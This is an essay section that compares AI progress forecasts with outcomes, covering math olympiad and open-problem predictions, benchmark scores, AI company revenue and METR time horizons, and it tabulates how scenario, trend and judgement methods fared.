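In 2021 Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the AI specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

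Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour him by two to one on this subject. That is not much evidence about Christiano's argument for continuity, and both men had thought the outcome unlikely. Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71 if his forecast is taken as 16%, both much worse than a guess of 50% would have scored. Christiano did better on a harder question, where he gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the most difficult problem, the sixth, and neither model solved it.

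Forecasts about harder mathematics were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Todd had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in August 2025 to compare his forecasts with other people's. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

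He blames two mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one in case the change didn't last. He also thought in percentage points, so after a score rose from 2% to 4%, he expected only small further gains. He now thinks a rise from 10% to 20% is about as large a step as one from 2% to 4%, since both double the score.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Erdil's 2023 forecast for the leading companies' revenue was about seven years too slow, and his 2025 revision was still at least two years too slow. Revenue was a good quantity for him to watch, but he didn't raise his forecast enough.

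Todd and most other forecasters were right to be cautious about AI's effect on the wider economy. They expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

Some people have overestimated AI progress, though the underestimates are better known. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several examples of predictions that were too high. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The second prediction seems to have been wrong by less than a year, but a bet on it would have lost.

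Larger groups have also overshot. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but it advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much because of the overshoot.

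### Comparing the methods

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like*, 2021 | Scenario | 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 | 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, 7 wrong |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Scenario | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Scenario | China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
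| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Trend | 50% time horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026, if extended | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Trend, adjusted by judgement | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours by November, on harder tasks |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Model | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | The group infers 1.7 from METR's estimates |
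| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Judgement | 8% and at least 16% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Judgement | Major open mathematics problem solved around 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | Judgement | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Erdil, 2023 | Judgement | Ten years for leading AI companies to earn $30 to $100 billion a year | About three years |

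Most of the forecasts in the table that missed were too low, many of them because AI began improving faster in 2024. That change affected forecasts of mathematics scores, task lengths and revenue at the same time. Averaging ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent ones. A forecaster who habitually guessed high would have done well in this period, but badly if progress had slowed.

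The rows also can't be ranked against each other, because they cover different questions. A fairer comparison uses one question that several people answered, and the best available is METR's time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026. Most of the LEAP panel expected 3 hours, which models reached in April. Todd expected 6 hours, which looked about right in October. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress at the pace of *AI 2027* would bring the time horizon to about 120 hours, or three working weeks.

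On this question the scenario's pace was about twenty times too high, although its revenue forecast had been too low. A plain extrapolation still required judgment, because the result depended on which stretch of the past the forecaster extended. From 15 minutes in March 2025, doubling every seven months gives 2 hours by December 2026, while doubling every four and a half months gives a little over 6 hours.

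Endpoint forecasts have barely been tested, since neither full automation nor the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear has arrived. The nearest thing to a result comes from the mathematics survey, where the researchers' median answer implied that AI would probably solve a famous open problem eventually. AI seems to have done so, but about 28 years sooner than they expected.

The next big test comes at the end of 2027. If no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project's November forecasts will have been too early. Erdil's date of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work would still be 18 years away.
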